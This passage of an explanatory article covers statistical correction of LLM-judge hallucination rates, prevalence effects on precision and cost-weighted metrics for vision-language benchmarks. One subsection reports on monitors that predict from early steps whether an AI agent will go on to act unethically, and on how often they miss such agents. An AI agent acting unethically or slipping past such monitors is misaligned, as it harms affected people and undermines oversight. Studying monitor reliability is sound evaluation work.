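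Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its errors cancel when 25% of answers are incorrect. With 1,000 judged answers, the usual 95% interval around the judge's raw count almost never contained the true rate, except at a few rates. (For Lee and colleagues a "positive" is a correct answer, so their sensitivity is the specificity of a hallucination judge, and vice versa.)

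Mapmakers sometimes adjust a map until its pixel count equals the sample-based estimate. Tyukavina and colleagues point out that this balances the errors without removing them. Tuning a judge's threshold in the same way would balance its errors at only one hallucination rate, so the estimate would be biased for a model with a different rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, one can work backwards from the flagged rate by solving the formula above for the true rate:

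true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The same formula corrects a map's counts when an annotator has assigned some wrong reference labels, and here the judge takes the annotator's place.

For the judge in the example, a flagged rate of 12% becomes (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 9.3%, and a flagged rate of 6% becomes (0.06 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 1.3%. The first model therefore hallucinates seven times as often as the second, although its flagged rate is only twice as high.

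### Rare hallucinations and weak judges

In practice, evaluators have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which is a set of answers that both people and the judge have labelled. For rare hallucinations, a small mistake in the specificity can ruin the correction:

| Specificity | Flagged rate of 12% becomes | Flagged rate of 6% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 8.1% | 0% |
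| 0.95 | 9.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.96 | 10.5% | 2.6% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. Changing it from 0.70 to 0.90 only moves the lower estimate from 1.5% to 1.2%.

Lee and colleagues give a standard error that includes the uncertainty from the calibration set. For hallucinations it is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + π² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s + c − 1)

Here p is the flagged rate among n answers, π is the corrected rate, c is the specificity measured on m₀ clean answers, and s is the sensitivity measured on m₁ hallucinated ones. With 10,000 judged answers and 100 calibration labels of each kind, the estimate of 1.3% has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. Nearly all of this error comes from uncertainty in the specificity, so judging more answers would barely reduce it.

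The correction can give a negative rate if the judge flags a smaller share of a sample than its estimated rate of false flags. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating* (2026), an audit of recommendation systems, three of the four corrected rates for one catalogue fell below zero. The judge's specificity on that catalogue was estimated from only three labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses the same correction to count similar pairs of review comments, and sets the estimate to zero whenever the judge flags less than 3.2% of pairs. That threshold comes from three false flags in 94 labels, so the real rate of false flags could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

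A weak judge also magnifies errors in the estimate. The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the truth. The formula divides any error in the numerator by J, so if sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the error becomes five times as large.

Evaluators who have people label a random sample can also estimate the rate from those labels alone, without the judge. For a true rate of 1.3%, about 530 labels give a standard error of half a percentage point. Using random labels to calibrate the judge would take about 3,500 for the same precision, even if the judge read an unlimited number of answers. Lee and colleagues derive how accurate a judge must be for its corrected estimate to improve on the labels alone. If it is equally accurate on hallucinated and clean answers, it must be right on about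 96% of each when the hallucination rate is 5%, and on 99% when the rate is 1%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

### Judge verdicts as strata

Map validators make better use of an imperfect map when they treat its classes only as strata for the sample. A judge's verdicts can serve as strata in the same way, and the stratified estimator from the question log example then applies.

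Suppose a judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 answers. People then label a random 150 of the flagged answers and find 93 hallucinations (62%), and label a random 250 of the others and find 5 (2%). The estimate is

0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2% = 9.2%

with a margin of error of 1.8 points. If people had labelled 400 answers at random and ignored the judge, the margin would have been 2.8 points, and they would have needed about 1,000 labels to match the stratified sample.

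This estimate requires correct human labels, but the judge doesn't have to be accurate. If the judge flagged answers at random, the estimate would still be right on average, though the evaluators would have gained nothing from using the judge. Tyukavina and colleagues stress the same point about maps. They discourage the older term "error-adjusted estimate" because it suggests that the map's own values enter into the result, but the map only supplies the strata and their weights.

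### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians in machine learning have reached a similar solution by another route. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, people label a random sample and the judge labels everything. The labelled sample shows how far the judge's count is off, and one subtracts the difference:

estimate = flagged rate overall − (flagged rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

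Suppose a judge model flags 12% of all answers. In a sample of 400, it flags 50 (12.5%), while people find 39 hallucinations (9.75%). The judge's rate in the sample is 2.75 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate for all answers is 12% − 2.75% = 9.25%.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ, which sets how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate overall − flagged rate in the sample)

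With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 the judge has no effect on the estimate. Survey statisticians have long used both the version with λ fixed at 1 and the version that estimates λ from the sample. In their protocol, Tyukavina and colleagues call the first a difference estimator and the second a regression estimator. They describe a 2021 study by Pickering and colleagues that combined a coarse map with a sample of sharper images. The map reduced the standard error of the estimated area of tree-cover loss in Peru from 9.1% to 5.1%, and that of wheat in Punjab, Pakistan, from 9.0% to 3.6%.

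Chen, Lu and colleagues compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They proved that in large samples PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is more precise still. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ with that weight is equivalent to averaging the hallucination rates people find among flagged and unflagged answers, in proportion to the size of each group. Map validators call this post-stratification because they apply the strata only after drawing the sample.

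The differences are large when hallucinations are rare. For the judge in the example, with 400 human labels and a very large number of judged answers, the standard errors in percentage points are:

| Use of the 400 human labels | True rate 9.3% | True rate 1.3% |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, judge ignored | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Random sample, Rogan–Gladen | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Random sample, PPI | 1.3 | 1.1 |
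| Random sample, weighted by verdict (or PPI++) | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 150 flagged and 250 unflagged answers | 0.9 | 0.37 |

At a true rate of 1.3%, ordinary PPI is worse than ignoring the judge because it gives the judge a weight of 1. The best weight is below 0.2, since most of the judge's flags are false.

The bottom-right figure is somewhat optimistic. At that rate, only about 0.3% of unflagged answers are hallucinated, so a sample of 250 would contain no hallucinations about half the time. The usual formula would then put the judge's miss rate at zero. By the rule of three, the unflagged answers could still add as much as 1.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

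PPI++ also needs enough labels to choose its weight. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few human labels, and its software does not report judge statistics with fewer than 15.

Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human preferences from Chatbot Arena. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, predicted how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. The researchers used 10% of the human votes for calibration and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. In the worst cases, the 90% interval around the judge's raw count never contained the true rate. The widths of the corrected 90% intervals were:

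| Method | Average width |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| PPI++ and its equivalents | 27 to 30 points |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the best intervals are about a third as wide as Rogan–Gladen's. But each comparison had between 41 and 49 calibration votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give an interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The judges, whose J was between 0.14 and 0.46, don't seem to have narrowed the intervals any further.

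### Old labels and new models

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over the other methods, which is that the calibration set need not resemble the answers under test. Suppose evaluators calibrated the judge on a set in which half of the answers were hallucinated, to see plenty of its errors, and then used it on a model with a true rate of 9.3%. The judge flags 12% of that model's answers, and the methods give:

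| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.3% |
| PPI | 19.5% |
| Weighting by verdict | 26.6% |

PPI gets the rate wrong because the judge flags too few answers in the calibration set and too many in the test set. Weighting by verdict gets it wrong because an unflagged answer is far more likely to be hallucinated in the calibration set than in the test set. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation where the true accuracy was 50% in the test set and ranged from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Only Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased. Chen and colleagues left such shifts to future work.

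However, Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when it judges a new model. They may change if the new model's hallucinations are subtler or if the judge shares some of its mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this on exam questions answered by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Using one calibration for both models produced a confident estimate that the worse model was better.

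When hallucinations are rare, a small difference in the judge's specificity between two models can reverse their ranking. Suppose model A hallucinates in 5% of answers and model B in 3%, and the judge's specificity is 0.95 on A's answers but 0.92 on B's, perhaps because B writes longer ones. The judge flags 8.8% of A's answers and 10.2% of B's. If evaluators correct both rates with A's calibration, they get 5.0% for A and 6.9% for B.

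Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval, before relying on a shared calibration. But that requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the saving in labeling work. If evaluators have to label some of each model's answers anyway, they can draw them at random from both the flagged and unflagged answers under test, and then estimate the rate without any assumption about how the judge behaves elsewhere. The Rogan–Gladen correction is mainly useful when evaluators can't collect new labels.

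### Flagged and accepted claims in cardiology

In most evaluations, nobody checks the claims that the judge accepted. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked both accepted and rejected claims, though for text rather than images. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, compared each claim with European cardiology guidelines. They tested four ways of retrieving the relevant passages, with three runs of each.

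The researchers audited all 606 claims that the judge flagged on its first pass. A physician confirmed 284 (47%) as hallucinations. The judge was wrong about 235, and the other 87 agreed with another source or with a different version of the guidelines. Counting every flag as a hallucination would have given about twice the confirmed number.

For the accepted claims, they took a sample of 300 and had a second judge, GPT-5.4, check it. It disputed 11 of them. The physician then reviewed all 11 disputed claims and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either judge's verdict:

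| Accepted claims | Share of the 300 | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second judge agreed | 96.3% | 89 | 2 (2.2%) |
| Second judge disputed | 3.7% | 11 | 3 (27.3%) |

Weighting the two groups by their shares gives a miss rate of 3.2%, while pooling them gives 5 in 100, or 5%. Masimov and colleagues write that pooling overstates the rate roughly threefold, but their figures give a factor of 1.6.

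This miss rate is the share of accepted claims that are wrong, so it can be low even if the judge misses most hallucinations. Masimov and colleagues use it to estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 claims the judge accepted are wrong. If so, the judge caught 284 of about 736 hallucinations, a sensitivity of 39%. The interval for the miss rate, 0.7% to 6.7%, corresponds to a sensitivity between 23% and 75%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the same claims recur across runs, and two of the five errors were the same wrong threshold in different answers.

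The judge flagged 4.1% of all these claims, and the estimated true rate is 4.9%. More than half of the flags were wrong and the judge missed most of the hallucinations, but these errors happened to almost cancel out, so the raw count was nearly right. A judge with fewer false flags could have produced a less accurate count.

### Judges for image answers

Two studies from 2026 compare judge models' verdicts on answers about images with human labels. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RSHBench, a set of 371 questions about satellite images. Three judge models receive the image and the tested model's reasoning and answer, and a majority vote determines whether the answer contains a hallucination. On 100 randomly chosen answers that people also labelled, GPT-5.2 matched the human labels on 95%, Qwen3-max on 75% and Gemini-3-pro on 67%.

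None of these percentages can be used to correct a flagged rate, because they don't separate misses from false flags. The paper also gives kappa and the Matthews correlation, and together the three figures are almost enough to reconstruct the counts. But all three stay the same if "hallucinated" and "clean" trade places, so two solutions remain. People found hallucinations in either 39 or 61 of the 100 answers:

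| Judge | Agreement | Sensitivity and specificity if 39 | Sensitivity and specificity if 61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 90% and 98% | 98% and 90% |
| Qwen3-max | 75% | 82% and 70% | 70% and 82% |
| Gemini-3-pro | 67% | 62% and 70% | 70% and 62% |

GPT-5.2 flagged 48.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers. The corrected rate is 53% under the first solution and 43% under the second, a ten-point gap despite 95% agreement. The second solution is more likely because GPT-5.2 flagged about 54% of all answers in the benchmark, whereas under the first solution it would have flagged only 36 of these 100 answers.

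The choice of judge also changes the ranking. LLaVA-1.5-7B has the lowest hallucination rate of the eight unmodified models according to GPT-5.2, and the highest (66.6%) according to Gemini-3-pro. Correcting Gemini's figure under the second solution gives 88%, about twice the 43% from GPT-5.2's flags. Gemini's error rates probably differ between models, as those of Fiedler's judges did, but there are so few labels that the 88% has a margin of error of about 35 points.

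The measured effect of RADAR, the paper's own method for reducing hallucination, also depends on the judge. RADAR zooms in on the relevant part of the image. It lowered the hallucination rate of the model GeoZero by about 12 points with GPT-5.2 as the judge and 13 with Qwen3-max. With Gemini-3-pro, the rate was 64.2% before and at least 63.6% after.

Agreement among judges cannot replace human labels. When the other two judges agreed with each other, Qwen3-max matched them 90% of the time, far more often than it matched people. A majority vote also lets the two weaker judges override GPT-5.2.

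The second study, *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026), tries to predict hallucinations from a VLM's internal states before the model writes anything. GPT-4 supplied the labels for 10,000 questions and eight VLMs. Three experts labelled 200 examples, and GPT-4 matched their consensus on 97%.

That sounds better than it is, because most of the hallucination rates in the study are between 5% and 15%, so a judge that never flagged anything would also score well. GPT-4 disagreed with the experts on six examples. If 10% of the 200 were hallucinated, the meaning of a flagged rate of 10% depends on which way those six went:

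| The six disagreements | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All misses | 70% | 100% | 14.3% |
| All false flags | 100% | 96.7% | 6.9% |

Misses are perhaps more likely, since Kogilathota and colleagues used lenient criteria to avoid false flags. GPT-4 compares each answer with the benchmark's reference answer, not with the image. Some of the questions come from POPE, so when POPE's label is wrong, GPT-4 may flag a VLM's correct answer.

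## What does a half-yes, half-no test hide about rare cases?

Overall accuracy can hide a complete failure on a rare class. If only 5% of the land has changed, a map that shows no change anywhere is still 95% accurate. *Accuracy and Area Estimation* (Olofsson, 2025) calls a similar map with 98% accuracy "useless for any realistic application".

Hallucination detectors can score well in the same way. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that estimates whether each object named in a caption is in the image. Most of the objects named in the paper's captions of COCO photographs were present, so a detector that called every object correct would have been right more than 84% of the time.

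POPE avoids this problem because half of its correct answers are "yes", so a model that gives the same answer every time scores 50%. But this also means that some of POPE's scores apply only where half of the questions are about something in the picture.

### The share of objects in an average image

An average COCO image contains 2.9 of the 80 kinds of object, or 3.6%, according to *Adapting Dense Vision-Language Relationships for Multi-label Classification with Partial Label* (2026). Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, the paper that introduced the collection, counted 3.5 kinds per image from a longer list of 91, or 3.8%. A test covering all 80 kinds in every image would have 27 questions about absent objects for each question about a present one, while POPE has equal numbers of each.

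The share in real use could be well above or below 4%. People who ask whether a photo contains a dog usually have some reason to expect one. But a program that searches an archive for photos of passports may go through thousands of images for each one that shows a passport.

Changing the mix of present and absent objects doesn't by itself affect recall or the false-yes rate. Accuracy, precision, F1 and kappa combine the two groups, so they depend on how often the objects are present.

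### Precision at a chosen prevalence

With the recall r and the false-yes rate f from a balanced test, one can calculate precision for any prevalence π:

precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

This is the stratified estimator again, with "present" and "absent" as the strata. The corrected labels of Neuhaus and Hein give these average counts over POPE's three versions:

| Model | Present: "yes" / "no" | Absent: "yes" / "no" | Recall | False-yes rate |
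|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 1,167.7 / 12.0 | 214.7 / 1,334.0 | 99.0% | 13.9% |
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 1,062.3 / 117.3 | 44.3 / 1,504.3 | 90.1% | 2.9% |

Both models date from 2024 and serve here only to show the arithmetic. The share of their "yes" answers that are false rises steeply as objects become rarer:

| Prevalence | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma 2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 3% |
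| 20% | 36% | 11% |
| 5% | 73% | 38% |
| 1% | 93% | 76% |

At a prevalence of 50%, there is one absent object for each present one. At 5%, there are 19, so the number of false "yes" answers for each true one grows by a factor of 19.

In 10,000 questions at a prevalence of 5%, InternVL2.5-26B would find 495 of the 500 present objects and PaliGemma 2 would find 450. But InternVL2.5-26B would also answer "yes" for 1,317 absent objects, compared with 272 for PaliGemma 2. InternVL2.5-26B would therefore give about 23 extra false answers for each extra object it found, compared with only 1.2 at a prevalence of 50%.

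InternVL2.5-26B would also be less accurate than a program that always answers "no". The model would answer 87% of the 10,000 questions correctly and the program 95%, although the program would never find anything.

By the same formula, if a model with a recall of 90% is to be right in nine out of ten "yes" answers at a prevalence of 5%, it can say "yes" to only about 0.5% of absent objects. POPE is too small to confirm a rate that low. A model with 8 errors on the 1,500 absent objects in one version of POPE has a 95% interval from 0.3% to 1.0%, so at the same recall and prevalence, 5% to 18% of its "yes" answers could be false.

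### Base rates for agent monitors

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same calculation to text agents rather than images. A monitor reads the first steps of an agent's work, none of them openly unethical, and predicts whether the agent will go on to do something unethical. The benchmark pairs unethical records with ethical ones, but also reports precision at a prevalence of 8%, to reflect how rare misbehaviour is in real use. At that prevalence, a monitor that catches 90% of unethical records and wrongly flags 10% of ethical ones is right about only 44% of the records it flags.

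Gemma 3 27B, one of the monitors tested, missed 14% of the unethical records and had a precision of 35% when 8% of records were unethical. These two figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 14% of the ethical records. On a balanced test, its precision would be about 86%.

The 8% is the weak point because it is the share of malicious requests among users' queries to chatbots, which *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges is only a proxy for how often agents misbehave. If the true rate of misbehavior were 1%, only 6% of Gemma's flags would be right.

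GPT-5.4 had 100% precision but missed 31% of the unethical records. Perfect precision in a test doesn't guarantee perfect precision in use, because a monitor that raises no false alarms on 1,000 ethical records could still have a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If one record in 1,000 were unethical, only 19% of the records flagged by a monitor with that rate and GPT-5.4's miss rate would be unethical.

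No single prevalence suits every user, so benchmarks should publish recall and the false-yes rate (or the equivalent rates for a monitor) so that readers can apply their own prevalence.

### Error rates that change with the questions

The formula assumes that r and f stay the same when prevalence changes. In practice, a different population usually brings different questions, and some absent objects draw false "yes" answers much more often than others. By POPE's original labels, InternVL2.5-26B answers "yes" to 4% of questions about random absent objects, 15% about popular ones and 24% about adversarial ones. At a prevalence of 5% and its recall of 93.5% under the same labels, 45% of its "yes" answers would be false if the absent objects were random and 83% if they were adversarial. The 73% in the earlier table is based on an average of the three versions, a mixture that probably no group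 of users would ask about.

The random version is the right one for someone who asks about all 80 kinds of object in every image. At a prevalence of 3.6%, its error rates imply that 53% of InternVL2.5-26B's "yes" answers and 18% of PaliGemma 2's are false. The averaged rates would have given 79% and 46%, so assuming fixed error rates would overstate the share of false "yes" answers in this case.

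The assumption can also make a model look too good. When people ask only about plausible objects, prevalence is higher, which helps precision, but the model is also more likely to say "yes" to the objects that are absent. At a prevalence of 30%, InternVL2.5-26B's "yes" answers would be false 38% of the time with the adversarial false-yes rate and 9% of the time with the random rate.

In *PVFH-Bench*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in newer models. For each of 258 COCO photographs, they had a VLM choose a clearly visible object and a similar but absent one, such as a newspaper and a magazine. They then asked ten models questions that assumed the absent object was there, such as whether it was to the left or right of the visible one. A model passed if it rejected the premise. As a control, they asked the same kinds of questions about a randomly chosen absent object.

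Qwen3.5-Plus accepted the false premise for 6% of the random objects and 25% of the lookalikes. On average, the models rejected the premise 73% of the time for random objects and 44% for lookalikes. Five of the ten models count twice in these averages, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without. The judge model came from the same Qwen family as some of the tested models, but scoring with an independent judge gave a similar drop of 28 points.

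To predict precision in use, an evaluator therefore needs the false-yes rate for each kind of absent object and the share of users' questions that are about each kind. If 90% of the absent objects were like POPE's random ones and 10% like its adversarial ones, InternVL2.5-26B's false-yes rate would be 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 24% = 6%.

### Missing parts on a production line

Sometimes the absence of an object is the rare case. A factory might use a VLM to check that every bicycle has its handlebar, when nearly all of them do. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MissingBench-Verified* with 452 photographs, each edited to remove one essential part, and the 452 originals. They asked nine VLMs released in 2026 whether the part was visible. The models answered correctly for 94% to 100% of the originals, but they noticed only 40% to 70% of the missing parts and hallucinated the rest.

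This test is balanced too. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 products on a production line lack the part, and that the models make errors at the same rates as in the test:

| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | Passing every product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the balanced test | 83.6% | 73.3% | 50% |
| Missing parts noticed, out of 100 | 70 | 47 | 0 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | 285 | 22 | 0 |
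| Share of flags that are right | 20% | 68% | – |
| Correct answers, out of 10,000 | 9,685 | 9,925 | 9,900 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash is the best of the nine models on the balanced test, but on the production line it would give fewer correct answers than an inspector who passed every product without looking. It would still be the better choice if missing parts were dangerous and checking a false alarm cost little.

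GPT-6.1 Sol would be right more than 99% of the time while missing over half of the defects. The estimate of 22 false alarms is uncertain because it is based on a single wrong answer across 452 originals. Its 95% interval is 4 to about 120, so the share of the model's flags that are correct could be anywhere from 28% to 92%.

The error rates might also differ for real defects. Annotators rated visible traces of editing on a five-point scale, and the edited images averaged 2.8 and the originals 1.4. These traces may have helped the models detect the defects.

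### Heavier sampling and separate figures

Map validators deal with rare classes partly through stratified sampling, in which they sample the rare class more heavily and then weight the results by area. A balanced benchmark also samples rare cases more heavily, but its results aren't weighted to correct for this.

The same method works for a rare type of hallucination. Suppose a VLM invents writing, such as a shop name, in one answer out of 500. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about two cases. Now suppose a keyword search shows that 5% of all answers quote writing, and that these include all the invented cases. People checking a random sample of 1,000 answers from this group would find about 40 cases. That is a rate of 4% in the group, or 0.05 × 4% = 0.2% of all answers.

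Zohrabi and colleagues train their detector in a similar way. They balance the training data so that the detector can't do well by calling everything correct, then restore the real prevalence with a formula that, for hallucinations, is

probability = b × g / (b × g + (1 − b) × (1 − g))

Here b is the probability of hallucination according to the balanced detector, and g is the share of objects that are usually hallucinated in similar circumstances. That share is higher late in a caption and for objects that the caption mentions only once. If b is 80%, the final probability is 17% when g is 5% and 63% when g is 30%.

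Validators also report separate figures for each class. Tyukavina and colleagues describe a comparison of global surface water maps that all had an overall accuracy between 98% and 100%. In a stratum made up mainly of shorelines, lakes and river banks, where errors were likely, their accuracy was only 74% to 89%, and the differences between the maps became visible.

Hallucination tests would need separate error rates for objects, colours, numbers and invented writing, for example, with enough cases of each type. POPE's random version has about 19 questions about the absence of each kind of object. A model that makes no errors on the 19 questions about, say, bears could still have a false-yes rate of about 15% for absent bears. The photographs in *MissingBench-Verified* cover 387 parts, none more than seven times, so they can't show whether a model is especially bad at noticing missing handlebars.

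### Omissions hidden in the largest group

Sampling a suspicious group more heavily doesn't help with the cases outside it. In map validation, these are places where the land changed but the map shows no change. Olofsson, Arévalo and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mitigating the effects of omission errors on area and area change estimates* that these omissions cause the most trouble when the unchanged area is very large.

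The full results of the pilot study of forest loss in Nepal, from Tyukavina and colleagues, show why:

| Stratum, according to the map | Share of Nepal | Loss found in 100 pixels | Estimated loss (thousand pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest loss | 1.6% | 85 | 470 |
| Forest gain | 2.5% | 10 | 84 |
| One-pixel strip around loss and gain | 6.6% | 5 | 111 |
| Stable forest, outer part | 24.9% | 2 | 167 |
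| Stable forest, interior | 17.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Stable land without forest | 46.5% | 1 | 156 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **988** |

More than half of the estimated loss lies outside the area mapped as loss. The one sampled pixel of loss in the bottom stratum represents 156,000 pixels, the same number that 28 sampled pixels represent in the mapped loss. If the random sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 16% lower. That pixel and the two pixels of loss in the outer forest account for about 92% of the estimate's sampling variance.

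This uncertainty can cost a country money. Some countries are paid for reducing deforestation, and Olofsson and colleagues warn that a few omissions can make it impossible to prove a reduction statistically.

Their remedy is to split the large strata so that each omission found in the sample carries less weight. One way to do this is to draw a buffer around the mapped change. In Nepal, the share of loss falls from 5% in the strip to 2% in the outer forest and none in the interior. But a buffer doesn't catch every omission, as the pixel in the bottom stratum shows.

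For a VLM, the large stratum is the unflagged answers. Suppose a judge model flags 2,000 of 100,000 answers for a rare type of hallucination and misses 490 cases among the other 98,000. If people label a random 200 of the unflagged answers, they will find about one case on average. Each case they find will count as 490 in the estimate of missed cases, and the standard error of that estimate will also be about 490.

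Suppose the judge also scores each answer, and 8,000 of the unflagged answers scored close to the threshold. If these 8,000 contain 400 of the 490 missed cases, labelling 100 answers from this group and 100 from the remaining 90,000 reduces the standard error to about 330.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 90,000 answers that look safest. If a sample of 100 of them contained no hallucinations, the upper limit under the rule of three would still be about 2,700 missed hallucinations among the 90,000. Lowering that limit to 300 would take about 900 labels, again with no hallucinations found.

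## How does the choice of metric change a safety conclusion?

Even if evaluators could count every error exactly, they would still have to decide how much a missed object matters compared with an invented one. Any metric that combines the two kinds of error into one number gives each a weight, and different weights can change how the models rank.

### Two rankings of the same models

The results that Neuhaus and Hein published for 17 models on POPE contain a clear example. The figures below use POPE's original labels and are averages over its three versions. The miss rate is the share of questions about present objects that a model answers with "no":

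| Model | F1 | Rank by F1 | Miss rate | False-yes rate | Rank by false-yes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B | 90.1% | 1 | 6.5% | 14.4% | 15 |
| Ovis2-8B | 90.0% | 2 | 14.0% | 5.1% | 6 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 88.7% | 12 | 16.9% | 4.3% | 5 |
| PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 87.4% | 14 | 20.3% | 2.7% | 1 |
| PaliGemma (3B) | 85.7% | 17 | 22.7% | 3.1% | 3 |

InternVL2.5-26B ranks first on F1, POPE's main metric, but has the third-highest false-yes rate, which is how often a model answers "yes" when asked about an object that isn't in the image. The three models with the lowest false-yes rates rank 14th, 16th and 17th on F1. Ovis2-8B has nearly the same F1 as InternVL2.5-26B but answers "yes" for only about a third as many absent objects.

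The reason lies in how F1 counts errors. Written with true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

A miss lowers F1 more than a false "yes" does, because it removes a true positive as well as adding a false negative, while a false "yes" only adds a false positive. For small changes, one miss lowers F1 as much as 2/F1 − 1 false yeses, which is 1.2 at an F1 of 90% and 3 at an F1 of 50%. InternVL2.5-26B has 207 fewer misses than PaliGemma 2 and 177 more false yeses, so its F1 is higher. The ratio of 1.2 follows from the formula and changes with the model's score; nobody chose it to suit a particular use.

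### The cost of each error

Expected cost is a metric that lets evaluators set these weights themselves. For a yes/no test it is

expected cost = π × m × C_miss + (1 − π) × f × C_yes

where π is the prevalence, m the miss rate, f the false-yes rate, and C_miss and C_yes the costs of a miss and a false "yes". *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommends expected cost for every system that outputs a category, and advises against F-scores and the Matthews correlation. As *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) shows, the ordinary error rate is a special case of it, in which all errors cost the same.

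For the earlier example of 10,000 questions at a prevalence of 5%, based on RePOPE's corrected labels, the total costs in units of one false "yes" are:

| | InternVL2.5-26B | PaliGemma 2 (3B) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 5 | 50 |
| False yeses | 1,317 | 272 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 10 false yeses | 1,368 | 769 |
| Cost if a miss counts as 50 false yeses | 1,571 | 2,758 |

The two models cost the same when

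C_miss / C_yes = (1 − π) × difference in false-yes rates / (π × difference in miss rates)

In the example, the break-even ratio is 1,045 extra false "yes" answers divided by 45 fewer misses, or about 23. InternVL2.5-26B is the better choice only if a miss does more than 23 times as much harm as a false "yes". If a person needs one minute to check and dismiss a false "yes", finding one more object has to be worth 23 minutes of that person's time. The break-even ratio is 1.2 at a prevalence of 50% and over 120 at 1%.

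The ratio also depends on which absent objects people ask about. At a prevalence of 5%, it is 12 with the error rates from POPE's random version and 36 with those from its adversarial version. The ranking of models can also depend on the labels. At a prevalence of 50%, with both types of error weighted equally, InternVL2.5-26B ranks above PaliGemma 2 under POPE's original labels and below it under the corrected ones.

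Extending the calculation to all 17 models, again at a prevalence of 5%, gives a different winner for each range of costs:

| Cost of a miss, in false yeses | Cheapest option | Rank by F1 (corrected labels) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 0.6 | Always answering "no" | – |
| 0.6 to 6 | PaliGemma 2 (3B) | 4 |
| 6 to 16 | InternVL2.5-78B | 2 |
| 16 to 43 | Ovis2-4B | 1 |
| 43 to 160 | InternVL2.5-26B | 10 |
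| 160 to several thousand | InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 17 |

The other twelve models are never the best choice, however misses are weighted against false alarms. The model with the lowest F1 is the best choice for someone who needs to avoid nearly all misses, since it missed only about 3 of 1,180 present objects. Because that count is so small, the last boundary, where this model becomes the best choice, is very rough.

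Map users face the same choice. Tyukavina and colleagues describe two uses of a deforestation map in which different errors matter more. If a government uses the map to send officers to stop illegal clearing, each false detection wastes a trip, so the map should have few of them, even if it misses some clearings. If validators use the map to define strata for a sample, it should include nearly all the deforestation. It can also include many false detections, because interpreters will check the sampled places anyway, but omissions in the large "unchanged" stratum would make the area estimate much less precise.

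A program that deletes a user's photograph whenever a VLM reports a weapon in it resembles the enforcement map, and PaliGemma 2's errors suit it better than InternVL2.5-26B's. A program that selects photographs for a person to examine resembles the sampling map, and could use InternVL2.5-26B if misses are harmful enough.

For most other purposes, Tyukavina and colleagues consider a map suitable if both accuracies are high and balanced, because its omissions and false detections then roughly cancel and the total area is about right. That reason doesn't apply to hallucination, because a false "yes" given to one user doesn't make up for an object missed for another.

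### Contrastive decoding and the move towards "yes"

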